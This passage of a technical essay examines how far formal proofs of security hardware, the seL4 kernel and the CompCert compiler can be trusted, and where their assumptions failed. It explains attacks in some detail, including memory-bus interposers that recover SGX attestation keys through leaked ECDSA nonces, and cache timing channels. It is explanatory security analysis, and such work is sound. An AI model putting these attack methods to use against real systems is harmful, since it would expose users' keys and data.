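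The Sancus proof was also flawed. It was done with pen and paper, whereas computer tools had checked VRASED's proofs. In *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, Busi, Degano and colleagues found another way for interrupts to leak information and had to repair the model as well as the hardware. The original theorem therefore did not hold even for its own model. They caution in their slides on the pavetrust website that the repair has not yet been proved, because that would mean reworking part of the original proof.

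Other designers had meanwhile built on these results, and so took on their assumptions. Bognar and colleagues name three systems, RATA, APEX and PURE, that reuse VRASED's code and security arguments and might share its flaws. They demonstrated an attack on APEX but did not test the others. *CASU* (2022), a design for secure software updates, also relies on VRASED to check each update and says it "inherits the security properties of VRASED".

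VRASED and Sancus are research prototypes, but some commercial chips have similar weaknesses. *Intellectual Property Exposure* (Bognar, Magnus and colleagues, 2024) reports fundamental shortcomings in a feature that protects code on widely used Texas Instruments MSP430 chips. *Wait a Cycle* (Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck, 2025) reports timing leaks in the cryptography of several small enclave systems, including Sancus. According to the paper, earlier analyses commonly dismissed such leaks on the assumption that small chips were less prone to them.

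### What SGX promises

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) brought enclaves to processors for ordinary computers and cloud servers. Some advocates of provable AI safety cite SGX as a step towards the provably compliant hardware they want.

SGX is supposed to protect an enclave from all other software on the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips. For attestation, Intel's Quoting Enclave signs a statement that identifies the code running in another enclave. A customer can check the signature before sending confidential data, but has to assume that the signing key has never left a genuine processor.

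SGX does not promise protection against side channels, which *SGAxe* calls a significant limitation. For example, an attacker who controls the operating system can interrupt an enclave after nearly every instruction and count the instructions to find out which branch it took. Piessens reports that more than 30 research projects have used the tool SGX-Step to interrupt enclaves this way. Intel's countermeasure, AEX-Notify, notifies an enclave of an interrupt so that the enclave can make its next instruction harder to isolate. Piessens describes this protection as probabilistic, unlike the exact padding in Sancus.

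### Foreshadow

In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues broke both of SGX's main guarantees using only software. Their program tried to read an enclave's data. The processor briefly used the data in further calculations before blocking the attempt, and, as with Spectre, the attacker could recover the data from traces in the cache.

The attack worked regardless of what code the enclave was running, and the attacker did not always need control of the operating system. Constant-time programming would not have helped, because the attack read the data directly instead of inferring it from the enclave's behaviour. Van Bulck and colleagues also extracted complete cryptographic keys from Intel's own enclaves. With these keys, an attacker could forge attestations that a program was running inside a genuine enclave.

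The software company Anjuna quotes the paper as saying that Foreshadow exploited a bug in how Intel built its processors and did not undermine the design of SGX. Intel can repair some bugs of this kind, and according to *SGX.fail*, it can in principle restore trust after an attack by updating the processor's internal code and having machines attest that they have the update. But the repairs did not prevent a later attack, described in *SGAxe*, from extracting the secret attestation key again.

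### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that targeted the connection between the processor and its memory. Each used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. SecurityWeek and Particle News report the costs:

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | about $50 | data from protected memory |
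| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | an SGX attestation key, in about 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | keys from newer Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys |

WireTap and TEE.fail, both by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observe the traffic. They succeed because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. No such scheme is secure in the encryption game, and the attackers put this weakness to practical use:

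1. They record the ciphertexts of known values. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the result as a dictionary for translating ciphertext back into data.
2. They watch the memory traffic while an enclave signs a message, and use the dictionary to work out k, a random number that the enclave must keep secret.
3. They calculate the signing key from k.

The last step takes only a line of algebra. In ECDSA, the signature method that SGX uses, a signature on a message with hash h consists of two numbers, r and s. If d is the signing key, then, leaving out the remainder operation:

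```
s = (h + r × d) / k
d = (s × k − h) / r
```

Everything on the right of the second line except k is public, so a single leaked k reveals the key. Constant-time signing code can still leak, because the attack uses the values the code stores, not its timing or the addresses it accesses.

The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that they had extracted a key from a machine "in fully trusted status", meaning it would have passed Intel's checks. TEE.fail also defeated Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect entire virtual machines instead of single enclaves. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also compromise the core of the operating system, and the attack then takes three minutes. Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on these virtual machines for part of its attestation, so an attacker with stolen keys could run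 AI programs unprotected while convincing a customer that the protection was on.

Each processor has its own key, but one stolen key can do damage far beyond the machine it came from. The electronics company Keysight (2025) points out that a customer who receives a valid signature cannot tell whether a genuine enclave or a thief produced it.

### When the owner is the attacker

Intel responded to WireTap by saying that such physical attacks fall outside SGX's threat model, its stated list of what an attacker can do. Particle News reports that Intel did not plan to list the attack in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically. It also says that the owner of a group of machines can use certificates during attestation to show which machines it controls and physically protects.

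The exclusion was public, and VRASED's designers had made the same one. It is also reasonable for many customers. Suppose a hospital rents servers from a cloud company with guarded buildings. If the hospital trusts the company's staff but worries about hackers taking over the operating system, an enclave can still help, and Intel's certificates can show that the server is in one of those buildings.

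But some customers use enclaves because they do not trust the machine's owner. Phala, Secret and Crust are networks in which independent operators run programs on their own computers, and attestation is supposed to assure users that the operators cannot read or alter those programs. Particle News reports that WireTap could let an attacker decrypt private data or fake proofs on such networks. An operator can install an interposer without breaking into a building, and already controls the operating system, which an outsider would have to compromise to use TEE.fail. Intel's certificates identify a machine's owner, which does not help users who distrust that owner.

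An inspector who relied on SGX to check what an AI company runs on its own chips would have the same problem. The company could attack the hardware with $1,000 of equipment, undisturbed, for as long as it liked. A proof that SGX resists every software attack would not prevent this.

Stronger defences are possible, but they have drawbacks. The slides for *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attack that needed about $10 of equipment, list two: stronger memory encryption and building the memory into the same unit as the processor. According to the slides, Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned the stronger encryption, and built-in memory is inflexible and limited in size.

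## The seL4 kernel and its stated assumptions

Enclaves exist because customers may not trust a machine's operating system. Another approach is to prove that the operating system works correctly, starting with its *kernel*. The kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single fault in it can compromise every program on the machine.

Mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code (Heiser, 2026). A *microkernel* is much smaller because it does only a few jobs, such as keeping programs out of each other's memory, switching the processor between them, and passing messages. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of seL4, a microkernel from Australia, meets its specification. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

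seL4 controls access through *capabilities*. A program can use a piece of memory or another object only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that the kernel stores on the program's behalf.

### The chain of proofs

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels. The *abstract specification* defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code, which had 8,700 lines in 2009 and which a compiler turns into a working kernel. Klein and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that each lower level *refines* the one above it, meaning that it does only what the higher level allows. For example, an abstract specification might allow the kernel to run any program that is ready. Code that keeps the ready programs in a queue and always runs the first one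 refines that specification.

The proof shows that if the C code and the specification are in matching states, then whenever the C code moves to a new state, the specification allows a step to a state that matches it. This works only if the kernel's data are consistent, so the team also proved more than 150 *invariants*, which are statements that hold before and after every request. For example, if a capability to reply to a program exists, that program is waiting for a reply.

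Each level refines the one above, so the C code refines the abstract specification. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, therefore, no program, even a malicious one, can make the kernel crash, run forever or overflow a buffer.

Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest into general tools and libraries. Student projects and work on a port to another processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 when there is no interrupt, but one line of code checked for 0.

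Later proofs extended the chain up to security properties and down to machine code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes theorems that the specification enforces three properties: programs cannot change data without permission (*integrity*), block each other's access to resources (*availability*), or learn each other's secrets (*confidentiality*). An automatic tool proves that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users of some versions no longer have to trust the compiler.

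The security theorems apply only to systems with suitable permissions. If two programs have capabilities to write to each other's memory, the kernel will let them. Confidentiality holds only between *domains*, groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule.

### Which configurations have which proofs

Developers can build seL4 for many processors and with many options, and each combination needs its own proofs. Andronick's first warning in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* is that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel. The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). Hypervisor support lets the kernel host virtual machines, each running its own operating system.

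| Processor and options | C code correct | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor support | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm with hypervisor support | yes | in progress | no | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | yes, since 2026 | no | no | no |
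| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | no |

The first row describes one board, the Sabre Lite. Another 32-bit Arm board has only the proof about the C code. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced a proof for RISC-V that reaches the machine code, but the Foundation's list does not include it.

No verified configuration runs the kernel on several processor cores at once or uses the x86 features for hosting virtual machines, though many practical systems need at least one of these.

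### What the proofs assume

seL4 publishes its assumptions in plain language. Two of them concern code that a kernel programmer would regard as part of the kernel. About 340 lines of Arm assembly, with a similar amount for other processors, handle entry to the kernel, exit from it, and direct access to hardware. Another 1,200 lines start the kernel when the machine boots. The main proof begins once this code has loaded the kernel and put it into a consistent initial state. The developers had proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification, but not the current one.

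The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating limits. An attack like row-hammer violates this assumption.

The proof also relies on an assumption about how the kernel manages caches and address translation. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using tables. It keeps recent translations in a small store, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When the kernel needs to clear the TLB or a cache, its C code calls short assembly routines. The proof assumes that these routines are correct and do not affect the kernel's own behaviour. According to the developers, that is true if the kernel uses them correctly.

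Virtual memory creates a subtler problem. The proof covers how the kernel uses address translation to separate programs, but the kernel's own addresses are translated too. If the kernel accidentally changed its own tables, it might write a number to an address and read back a different one. The model assumes this does not happen. The developers justify the assumption by proving conditions that should rule it out, but Isabelle does not force them to include every condition that matters, so, they write, "you have to trust us" that the list is complete.

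A network card with a faulty driver could overwrite the kernel through direct memory access. The proof therefore assumes that devices with such access are absent or well-behaved, and in practice someone has to verify their drivers. Some machines have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but no verified configuration accounts for it.

The last assumption on the list, which applies only to the confidentiality theorem, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers add, "We know this not to be the case."

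They separately mention two further assumptions, that the logic of Isabelle/HOL is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. They consider the assumptions on the main list much more likely to cause trouble.

### How a theorem survives a false assumption

The confidentiality theorem applies to any two runs of the system that start in the same state except for a secret in domain A. If A has no permission to send information to domain B, everything B can observe in the model must be the same in both runs. B can observe its registers, its memory and the kernel's answers to its requests. The model contains no caches or clock, so B cannot observe how long anything takes.

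The theorem is true of the model regardless of how real caches behave. The false assumption is needed only to infer from the theorem that B can learn nothing about A's secret on a real machine.

The theorem still rules out every storage channel inside the kernel, which is a large class of leaks. Suppose the kernel returned one error code to B when A had used a lot of memory and a different one when A had not. A malicious program in A could then send B a secret one bit at a time. The theorem does not rule out timing channels, in which A influences how quickly B's instructions run.

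### The record since 2009

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since the proof was completed in 2009, or an integrity defect since the integrity proofs. The verified part of the kernel now has about 10,000 lines. In the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code (hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code), even in verified configurations.

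The seL4 project itself reports that defects have turned up only in the unverified parts of its code. This is an unusually good comparison because the same project maintains the verified and unverified parts and runs hundreds of tests on every change. Part of the difference may come from the kind of code involved, since code for multiple cores or direct hardware access is harder to get right.

The record also depends on what counts as a defect. A functional-correctness defect is a difference between the verified code and the abstract specification, so the kernel can follow the specification perfectly and still surprise users if the specification is not what they want. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has fully proved that the specification matches the English descriptions in seL4's reference manual. For example, the request `seL4_Recv`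 waits until another program sends a signal. Verifying a program that uses it requires a theorem about what is true when the request returns. Sison's group is now proving such theorems for some requests.

### The fixes in version 13.0.0

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists three security-relevant fixes. Two of them repaired bugs that could crash the entire system.

One of these bugs affected Arm kernels in versions 12.0.0 and 12.1.0 that used several cores and hosted virtual machines. seL4 represents a virtual machine's processor as an object called a VCPU, which normally belongs to a thread (a running sequence of instructions). If a program sent an interrupt to a VCPU that belonged to no thread, the kernel followed a null pointer and tried to read from address 0. Most machines have no memory there, so the kernel halted.

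Hugo V.C. (2024) asked on the seL4 mailing list whether an attacker could use either crash bug to do more than halt the kernel. The developer Indan Zupancic worked out what the null pointer would do on an unusual machine that did have memory at address 0:

1. The kernel reads a number from that memory and uses it to decide which processor core to contact.
2. If the number belongs to a real core, the interrupt arrives as usual and no harm results.
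3. If it does not, the kernel writes the value 1 to a location beyond the end of a table, at most about 4 kilobytes away on a 64-bit machine.
4. The kernel then waits forever for an answer, while holding a lock that the other cores need.

To take over the system, an attacker would need that single 1 to land somewhere that both gave them more privileges and prevented the endless wait. Zupancic thought this very unlikely. Hugo V.C. replied that a 1 in the right place can be fatal, and that software developers often misjudge the effects of memory bugs. It had once taken him a few months to exploit a bug that was supposed to be almost impossible to exploit. Neither reported an actual attack on seL4.

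The other crash bug involved an instruction that discards the cached copy of some data. On 64-bit Arm processors, this instruction needs permission to write to the data. From version 5.0.0 onwards, seL4 also ran it for programs that could only read the data, so the processor raised a fault while the kernel was running and the system crashed. Zupancic described seL4 as "more permissive than the actual hardware" and found no effects beyond the crash.

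This cache bug occurred only on 64-bit Arm kernels without hypervisor support, none of which were verified at the time. The first verified 64-bit Arm configuration appeared in version 13.0.0 and includes hypervisor support. The 32-bit Arm kernels, which already had proofs, did not have the bug.

Zupancic remarked that verification would have found the null-pointer bug, and it probably would have, because the functional-correctness theorem rules out such errors. But the theorem assumes that cache operations work, so a proof for the affected 64-bit kernels could have succeeded without revealing the cache bug.

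The third fix dealt with memory that the kernel clears before a program reuses it. On some Arm processors, the zeros did not reach main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. *Sel4test CACHEFLUSH0004 failure* seems to describe the same fault. A test wrote the value C0FFEE to a page of memory, deleted the page and mapped it again, and C0FFEE was still there. The Foundation considered the fault hard to exploit because systems should not reuse memory across security boundaries. But the fault went back to version 4.0.0, and the Foundation did not say that it was limited to unverified configurations. It acknowledged that the fault "breaks functional correctness" in one sense, since a program could see old data in a page that the kernel had supposedly cleared.

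### Crashes in a verified configuration

Two years later, version 16.0.0 fixed a crash that did affect verified configurations. It was present in every earlier version of seL4 for 32-bit Arm without hypervisor support, which includes the configuration with the most complete set of proofs. A program could trigger it as follows:

1. The program maps a page of memory, so that a virtual address leads to it.
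2. It removes the table on which the mapping depends. The address no longer leads anywhere, but the program's capability for the page still records it.
3. It uses this outdated capability to request a cache operation.

The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, so the processor raised a fault during the cache operation and the system crashed. Standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger this crash, but a component with general authority over unused memory could create them. The seL4 Foundation had already documented that outdated capabilities still authorize cache operations.

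The Foundation attributes this crash to the assumption about cache operations, so the crash does not contradict the claim of zero defects in verified code. But the kernel still lacked a check that it needed. The proof could not show that the check was missing, because in its model cache operations never affect the kernel. Klein and colleagues had stated this assumption in 2009, and the developers had warned that such assumptions were the most likely source of trouble, yet the fault remained for as long as the proof had existed.

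The same release fixed a fault in how Arm kernels with hypervisor support switch between threads. A badly timed switch could overwrite one virtual machine's value in a processor register with another's. The fault also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the switching code is correct. No configuration with hypervisor support had an integrity theorem, so the fault did not contradict one.

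The most serious recent fault was in unverified code. Version 13.0.0 added support for 64-bit virtual machines on x86. In some kernels with this feature, a malicious virtual machine could work with the program that managed it to run arbitrary code inside the kernel. Version 16.0.0 fixed the fault two years later. Version 14.0.0 had already fixed another critical fault in unverified x86 code, present since version 4.0.0, that let programs crash the system (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release*, 2025).

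Unfinished proofs have also exposed faults. Version 14.0.0 fixed a bug in which the kernel could undo a change to a virtual machine's timer. Two people found it independently while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm. Several of the faults fixed in version 16.0.0 were found during proofs for the real-time extensions.

### Spectre, Meltdown and timing channels

Spectre leaks secrets through the cache, which seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover. The C code still behaves as the specification requires. Meltdown, an attack related to Foreshadow, let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read the kernel's memory. This contradicted none of seL4's theorems, because seL4 has no confidentiality theorem for x86. But a user who took "verified" to mean that secrets were safe on these machines would have been wrong.

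A simpler attack works even without Spectre. Suppose that a malicious program T, the Trojan, knows a secret, and a program S, the spy, wants to learn it. seL4 lets neither program access the other's memory, but they take turns on the same processor:

1. S reads enough of its own memory to fill the cache.
2. When T runs, it reads a lot of its own memory if the next bit of the secret is 1, and does nothing if the bit is 0.
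3. S times how long it takes to read its memory again. If T has pushed S's data out of the cache, the reads are slow and S records a 1. Otherwise it records a 0.

T must cooperate here, but it need not have been written to be malicious. Trustworthy Systems, the research group at UNSW Sydney behind seL4, points out in *Time Protection* that Spectre can turn even trustworthy code into a Trojan. The group calls timing channels the last fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems.

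### What time protection does

*Time protection* is the group's attempt to close these channels in the kernel, without relying on programs to cooperate. It uses three methods:

- **Partitioning:** The kernel gives S and T memory that occupies different parts of the large shared caches, so T cannot push out S's data.
- **Flushing:** The small caches and branch predictors inside a processor core cannot be divided in this way, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches from T to S.
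- **Padding:** The time needed for a switch can depend on what T did. The kernel therefore adds a wait, as Sancus does around interrupts, so that S always starts after the same delay.

Qian Ge and colleagues built these methods into seL4 and measured leaks on x86 and Arm processors. The methods worked where the hardware supported them, but none of the processors supported them fully. According to Sison, all of them lacked a way to reset some of the state inside a core, and some had no way to switch off the feature responsible. The x86 processors could not flush their smallest caches without flushing all the others, which is very slow.

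The group therefore wants a new contract between hardware and software, much like the leakage contracts proposed for constant-time code. Researchers at ETH Zürich have added an instruction, `fence.t`, to an open RISC-V processor. The instruction resets all the state inside a core and then waits until a set time. Software can also flexibly divide the same platform's shared cache and flush one part at a time.

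Suppose domain S may send data to domain T through shared memory, but T must not send anything back. T's reads still change what is in the cache, and S can detect the change by timing its own reads. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that copying the data between separate areas of memory during a domain switch closes this channel, with an overhead of about 19–34% per page. Clearing the cache by filling it with other data can still leak information, and is infeasible to verify without knowing exactly how the processor chooses what to remove from the cache.

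### How far the proof has come

A proof of time protection can show that S's running time depends only on parts of the hardware that T cannot influence or that the kernel has reset, so it does not need to predict how long each instruction takes. This requires proving that the kernel touches only appropriate memory while it works for each domain.

The group originally planned to have the abstract specification record every address the kernel touched, and then prove that these addresses stayed within the right domain's memory. But many existing proofs relied on reads changing nothing, and recording a read changes the record. The change appeared in more than 125 places, and more than 685 existing proofs were still broken after the team had repaired some others.

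The new plan is to prove the invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside a fixed set of addresses. The addresses that the kernel accesses through those references should then also stay within the set. In September 2026, the proof of this invariant for the abstract specification was still in progress. The team then has to prove that the result holds for the C code and extend it to communication between domains. The project had stalled after its earlier funding ended, until the Cyberagentur, a German government agency, began funding it in 2025.

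A finished proof will apply only to processors that meet the new contract. The company PlanV intends to verify the hardware that implements `fence.t`, so that this part of the contract is not just assumed.

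## The CompCert compiler and its unproved parts

The machine-code proofs for seL4 rely on a tool that compares an ordinary compiler's output with the kernel's C code. Xavier Leroy's team instead proved that their C compiler, CompCert, is itself correct, so users need not check each program it produces.

Ordinary compilers sometimes cause *miscompilation*, in which the machine code silently behaves differently from the source program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give this example:

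```
signed char x = 1;
unsigned char y = 255;
return x > y;
```

The result should be 0, because 1 is not greater than 255. The version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned 1 at every optimisation level.

### What the theorem promises

CompCert's theorem has roughly this form:

> If CompCert translates the source program S into the assembly program C, and S has no undefined behaviour, then every behaviour of C is one that S allows.

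A behaviour is what the outside world can observe, such as the program's output and whether it stops. It does not include running time, so a compiler can satisfy the theorem and still break constant-time code.

A C program can allow several behaviours because the language leaves some choices to the compiler. In the expression f() + g(), for example, the compiler may call either function first. If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the compiled program may print "ab" or "ba", but not "aa".

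Undefined behaviour is more dangerous. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds, such as following a null pointer, and a program that does any of them may then do anything. Compilers use this freedom to produce faster code. Yang and colleagues cite a case in Google's Native Client, which confines untrusted programs. A routine change introduced the expression 1<<32, which is undefined for 32-bit numbers, and the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that does nothing. CompCert's theorem would not exclude this, because the source program had no defined meaning to preserve.

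The theorem also doesn't promise that compilation will succeed. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, each closer to assembly than the last. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, to prove that each translation preserves the program's behaviour. Together, these proofs cover the middle of the path from a text file to a working program. In 2011 the whole path looked like this:

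```
C source text
   |   parse the text, work out types and conversions      NOT PROVED
   v
C program as a data structure
   |   simplify, optimise, choose registers                PROVED
   |   and instructions
   v
assembly program as a data structure
   |   expand pseudo-instructions, print as text           NOT PROVED
   v
assembly text
   |   assemble and link, using other developers' tools    NOT PROVED
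   v
machine code
```

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years searching for compiler bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A program with undefined behaviour can give different results under two correct compilers, so Csmith has to avoid such behaviour while still producing complicated code.

It does this partly by analysing each program as it writes it. Suppose Csmith has written a loop whose first line safely stores a number at the address in a pointer p. If it then adds a line at the end that sets p to null, the first line becomes unsafe when the loop repeats. Csmith checks for this when it completes the loop, and deletes lines from the end until the program is safe again. It also adds checks to the program itself, for example by replacing ordinary arithmetic with functions that guard against overflow.

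Each program finishes by printing a checksum of its variables. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. This method cannot detect a mistake that all the compilers share, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

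"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a study that reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reports their highest priority. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

Many of the bugs were in optimisations that are correct only under certain conditions. For example, LLVM could simplify the test "x = c1 or x < c2" to "x < c2" if c1 is less than c2. One version wrongly simplified "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3" because it checked the condition with unsigned arithmetic, which treats −3 as a very large positive number. The two tests disagree when x is 0. Anyone trying to prove this optimisation correct would have had to show that the tests agree for every x, and would have found the mistake.

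CompCert had no bugs of this kind in its optimisations, but Csmith found six miscompilations in its unproved front end. One affected this line, where x is an unsigned number:

```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The expression 1 && x is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC returned 0 because it compared the values as unsigned numbers instead of signed ones. As a 32-bit unsigned number, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295, which is greater than both 0 and 1. Partly in response to these reports, Leroy extended the proved part of CompCert to include C's implicit conversions between types.

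Yang and colleagues then used Csmith to test the version under development in early 2011 for about six CPU-years and found no miscompilations. Csmith found miscompilations in every other compiler in the study. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented bugs, though only for the features that Csmith covered, which did not include floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers.

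John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran two million more programs through CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 and again found no miscompilation. With optimisation switched off, GCC and LLVM's C compiler, Clang, did almost as well, making only one mistake between them. But CompCert produced faster code than they did at that setting, and Regehr expected both to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimisation switched on. Leroy replied that Csmith had helped greatly in finding cases that CompCert did not handle, where it stopped with an internal error, a kind of failure the theorem allows.

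### A number too large for its instruction

Csmith also exposed a problem in how CompCert described PowerPC processors. When a function starts, it reserves memory for its variables, called a stack frame, by moving an address in register r1 downwards. For a function with a very large stack frame, CompCert produced this instruction:

```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

The instruction was supposed to move the address down by 44,432 bytes, but its 16-bit field for that number can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767.

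CompCert's model of the processor had no such limit. *Library Asm*, the model's annotated source, mentions the omission. It explains that the assembler will report an error if a number is too large, and that CompCert's code generator keeps numbers within the range. But the proved part of the compiler treats the creation of a stack frame as one *pseudo-instruction*, which does not exist on the real processor. The unproved printing stage expanded the pseudo-instruction into the faulty instruction.

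The assembler rejected it, as the developers had expected, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program. If the assembler had silently kept only the lowest 16 bits, the number would have become 21,104. The program would then have moved the address upwards, into memory that other functions were using. CompCert's theorem would still have been true, because it concerns a processor without the 16-bit limit. CompCert's *Module Asm*, the documentation for a later version, includes the same note about the limit.

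### What users still have to trust

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything outside the proof that could cause a miscompilation. They looked at CompCert and two extended versions, one of which they had helped develop.

| What users trust | What could go wrong | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | It accepts a false proof | About one critical bug a year in Coq, none known to have affected CompCert |
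| Extraction to OCaml | The program that runs differs from the one in the proof | None known to cause miscompilation |
| External oracles | Unproved helper programs violate the proof's assumptions | None known to cause miscompilation |
| C semantics and front end | CompCert interprets a program differently from the C standard | A few, in unusual programs |
| Assembly semantics | The model differs from the processor | Several |
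| Expansion and printing | The assembly text differs from the proved program | Most of the bugs |
| Assembler and linker | Other tools introduce an error | Outside CompCert |

The developers wrote most of CompCert in Coq's own language. Coq translates this code into the programming language OCaml, a step called *extraction*, and an ordinary OCaml compiler turns the result into an executable program. Nobody has proved either step correct.

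*Oracles* are helper programs that the developers wrote directly in OCaml, usually for speed. One of them decides which variables to keep in registers. CompCert can check an oracle's output before using it, so a bad output need not cause a miscompilation. A subtler risk is that Coq assumes a function always returns the same output for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of an OCaml function that counts its calls and returns the total. Coq can prove that two calls return equal numbers, but when the program runs, they return 1 and then 2. Monniaux and Boulmé found no place where CompCert makes this mistake.

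The C semantics formally describes what C programs mean. To let people test this description, Campbell built an equivalent version that can run test programs, presented in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, who preferred to check GCC's output because he could not be certain that CompCert and the seL4 proofs made the same assumptions about C. Two correct proofs may therefore not combine into a proof of the whole system if their assumptions differ.

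Errors in the assembly semantics can go unnoticed because they do not always affect the code that CompCert currently produces. Many pseudo-instructions overwrite registers when the printing stage expands them, and the model has to list these registers. On several processors the lists were incomplete. For example, some omitted the register that holds the return address, where execution continues after a function finishes. This did no harm because CompCert's functions saved the address in memory before the register was overwritten.

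But a common optimisation skips this saving step in functions that call no other functions. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a developer could have added it to CompCert with a complete correctness proof and still have caused the compiler to generate incorrect code. The proof would have succeeded because the register kept its value in the model, but the compiled function could have jumped to the wrong place.

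The expansion and printing stage had already caused miscompilations. Code that copies a block of memory uses spare registers, and it must not overwrite a register holding an address it still needs. On four types of processor, CompCert checked for this conflict incorrectly and produced a faulty program, which the assembler and linker accepted. In one of the extended versions, the printing code wrote the instruction "and" where the proved program had "nand", which gives the opposite result. Few programs use "nand", and the developers found the mistake by compiling random programs.

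Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the proved parts. They noted that academic researchers pay a lot of attention to removing extraction and axioms from the trusted computing base, though neither has caused a known bug. They think the most urgent task is to check CompCert's model of assembly against real processors. They also recommended systematic tests of the printing code, which is an ordinary engineering task.

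### What has changed since 2011

CompCert's developers have extended the proof to the type checker and a large part of the parser. Large C programs consist of many files that developers compile separately, and the theorem has covered separate compilation since version 2.7 in 2016. CompCert (2025) still describes the result as a proof about generated assembly code, so the assembler and the real linker remain outside it.

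Valex, a commercial tool available for some processors, checks this last stage by comparing the finished machine code with the assembly program that CompCert generated. CompCertELF, a research project, extends CompCert's proof to machine code for x86 processors.

Developers have also begun to shrink the printing stage, where most of the bugs were. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the company Framatome uses CompCert to produce software that can shut down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of the control logic, and one program translates it into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks the translation. CompCert, with all its unproved extensions switched off, then compiles the C code.

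The resulting programs copy many small blocks of memory, which CompCert did slowly and with unproved code. Berard and Kreckel moved most of this work into a proved stage of an extended version of CompCert. That stage breaks each copy into pieces that the processor can handle directly. For instance, it splits the copying of a suitably aligned nine-byte block into two four-byte copies and one single-byte copy. The unproved code then only has to print each piece. Monniaux and Boulmé had suggested a similar change. Combined with merging neighbouring copies, Berard and Kreckel's version made the affected functions 1.64 times as fast on average.

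Berard and Kreckel could not completely remove the unproved step, because CompCert's memory model cannot treat parts of a pointer as ordinary bytes. Framatome must also do some work before it can use the new version in its products. Even then, Berard and Kreckel write, a proof that the translation is correct will not replace comprehensive testing of the whole control system.

Faults have continued to appear in CompCert's models and in other parts that the proof does not cover. According to CompCert's *Releases* (2019), version 3.5 corrected two errors in the processor models. In both cases the generated code was right but "was proved correct against the wrong specification". One error was a missing PowerPC rule that some instructions treat register 0 as the number zero, whatever it contains. The model in version 1.6 already lacked this rule for loads that add two registers to get an address,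 so the error had lasted more than seven years. Neither the proof nor Csmith had exposed it.

CompCert 3.14, released in 2024, corrected a wrong instruction for creating stack frames on Windows. In February 2026, CompCert 3.17 fixed errors in how the front end handles "switch" statements and calculates constants.

### CakeML: a compiler that compiles itself inside the prover

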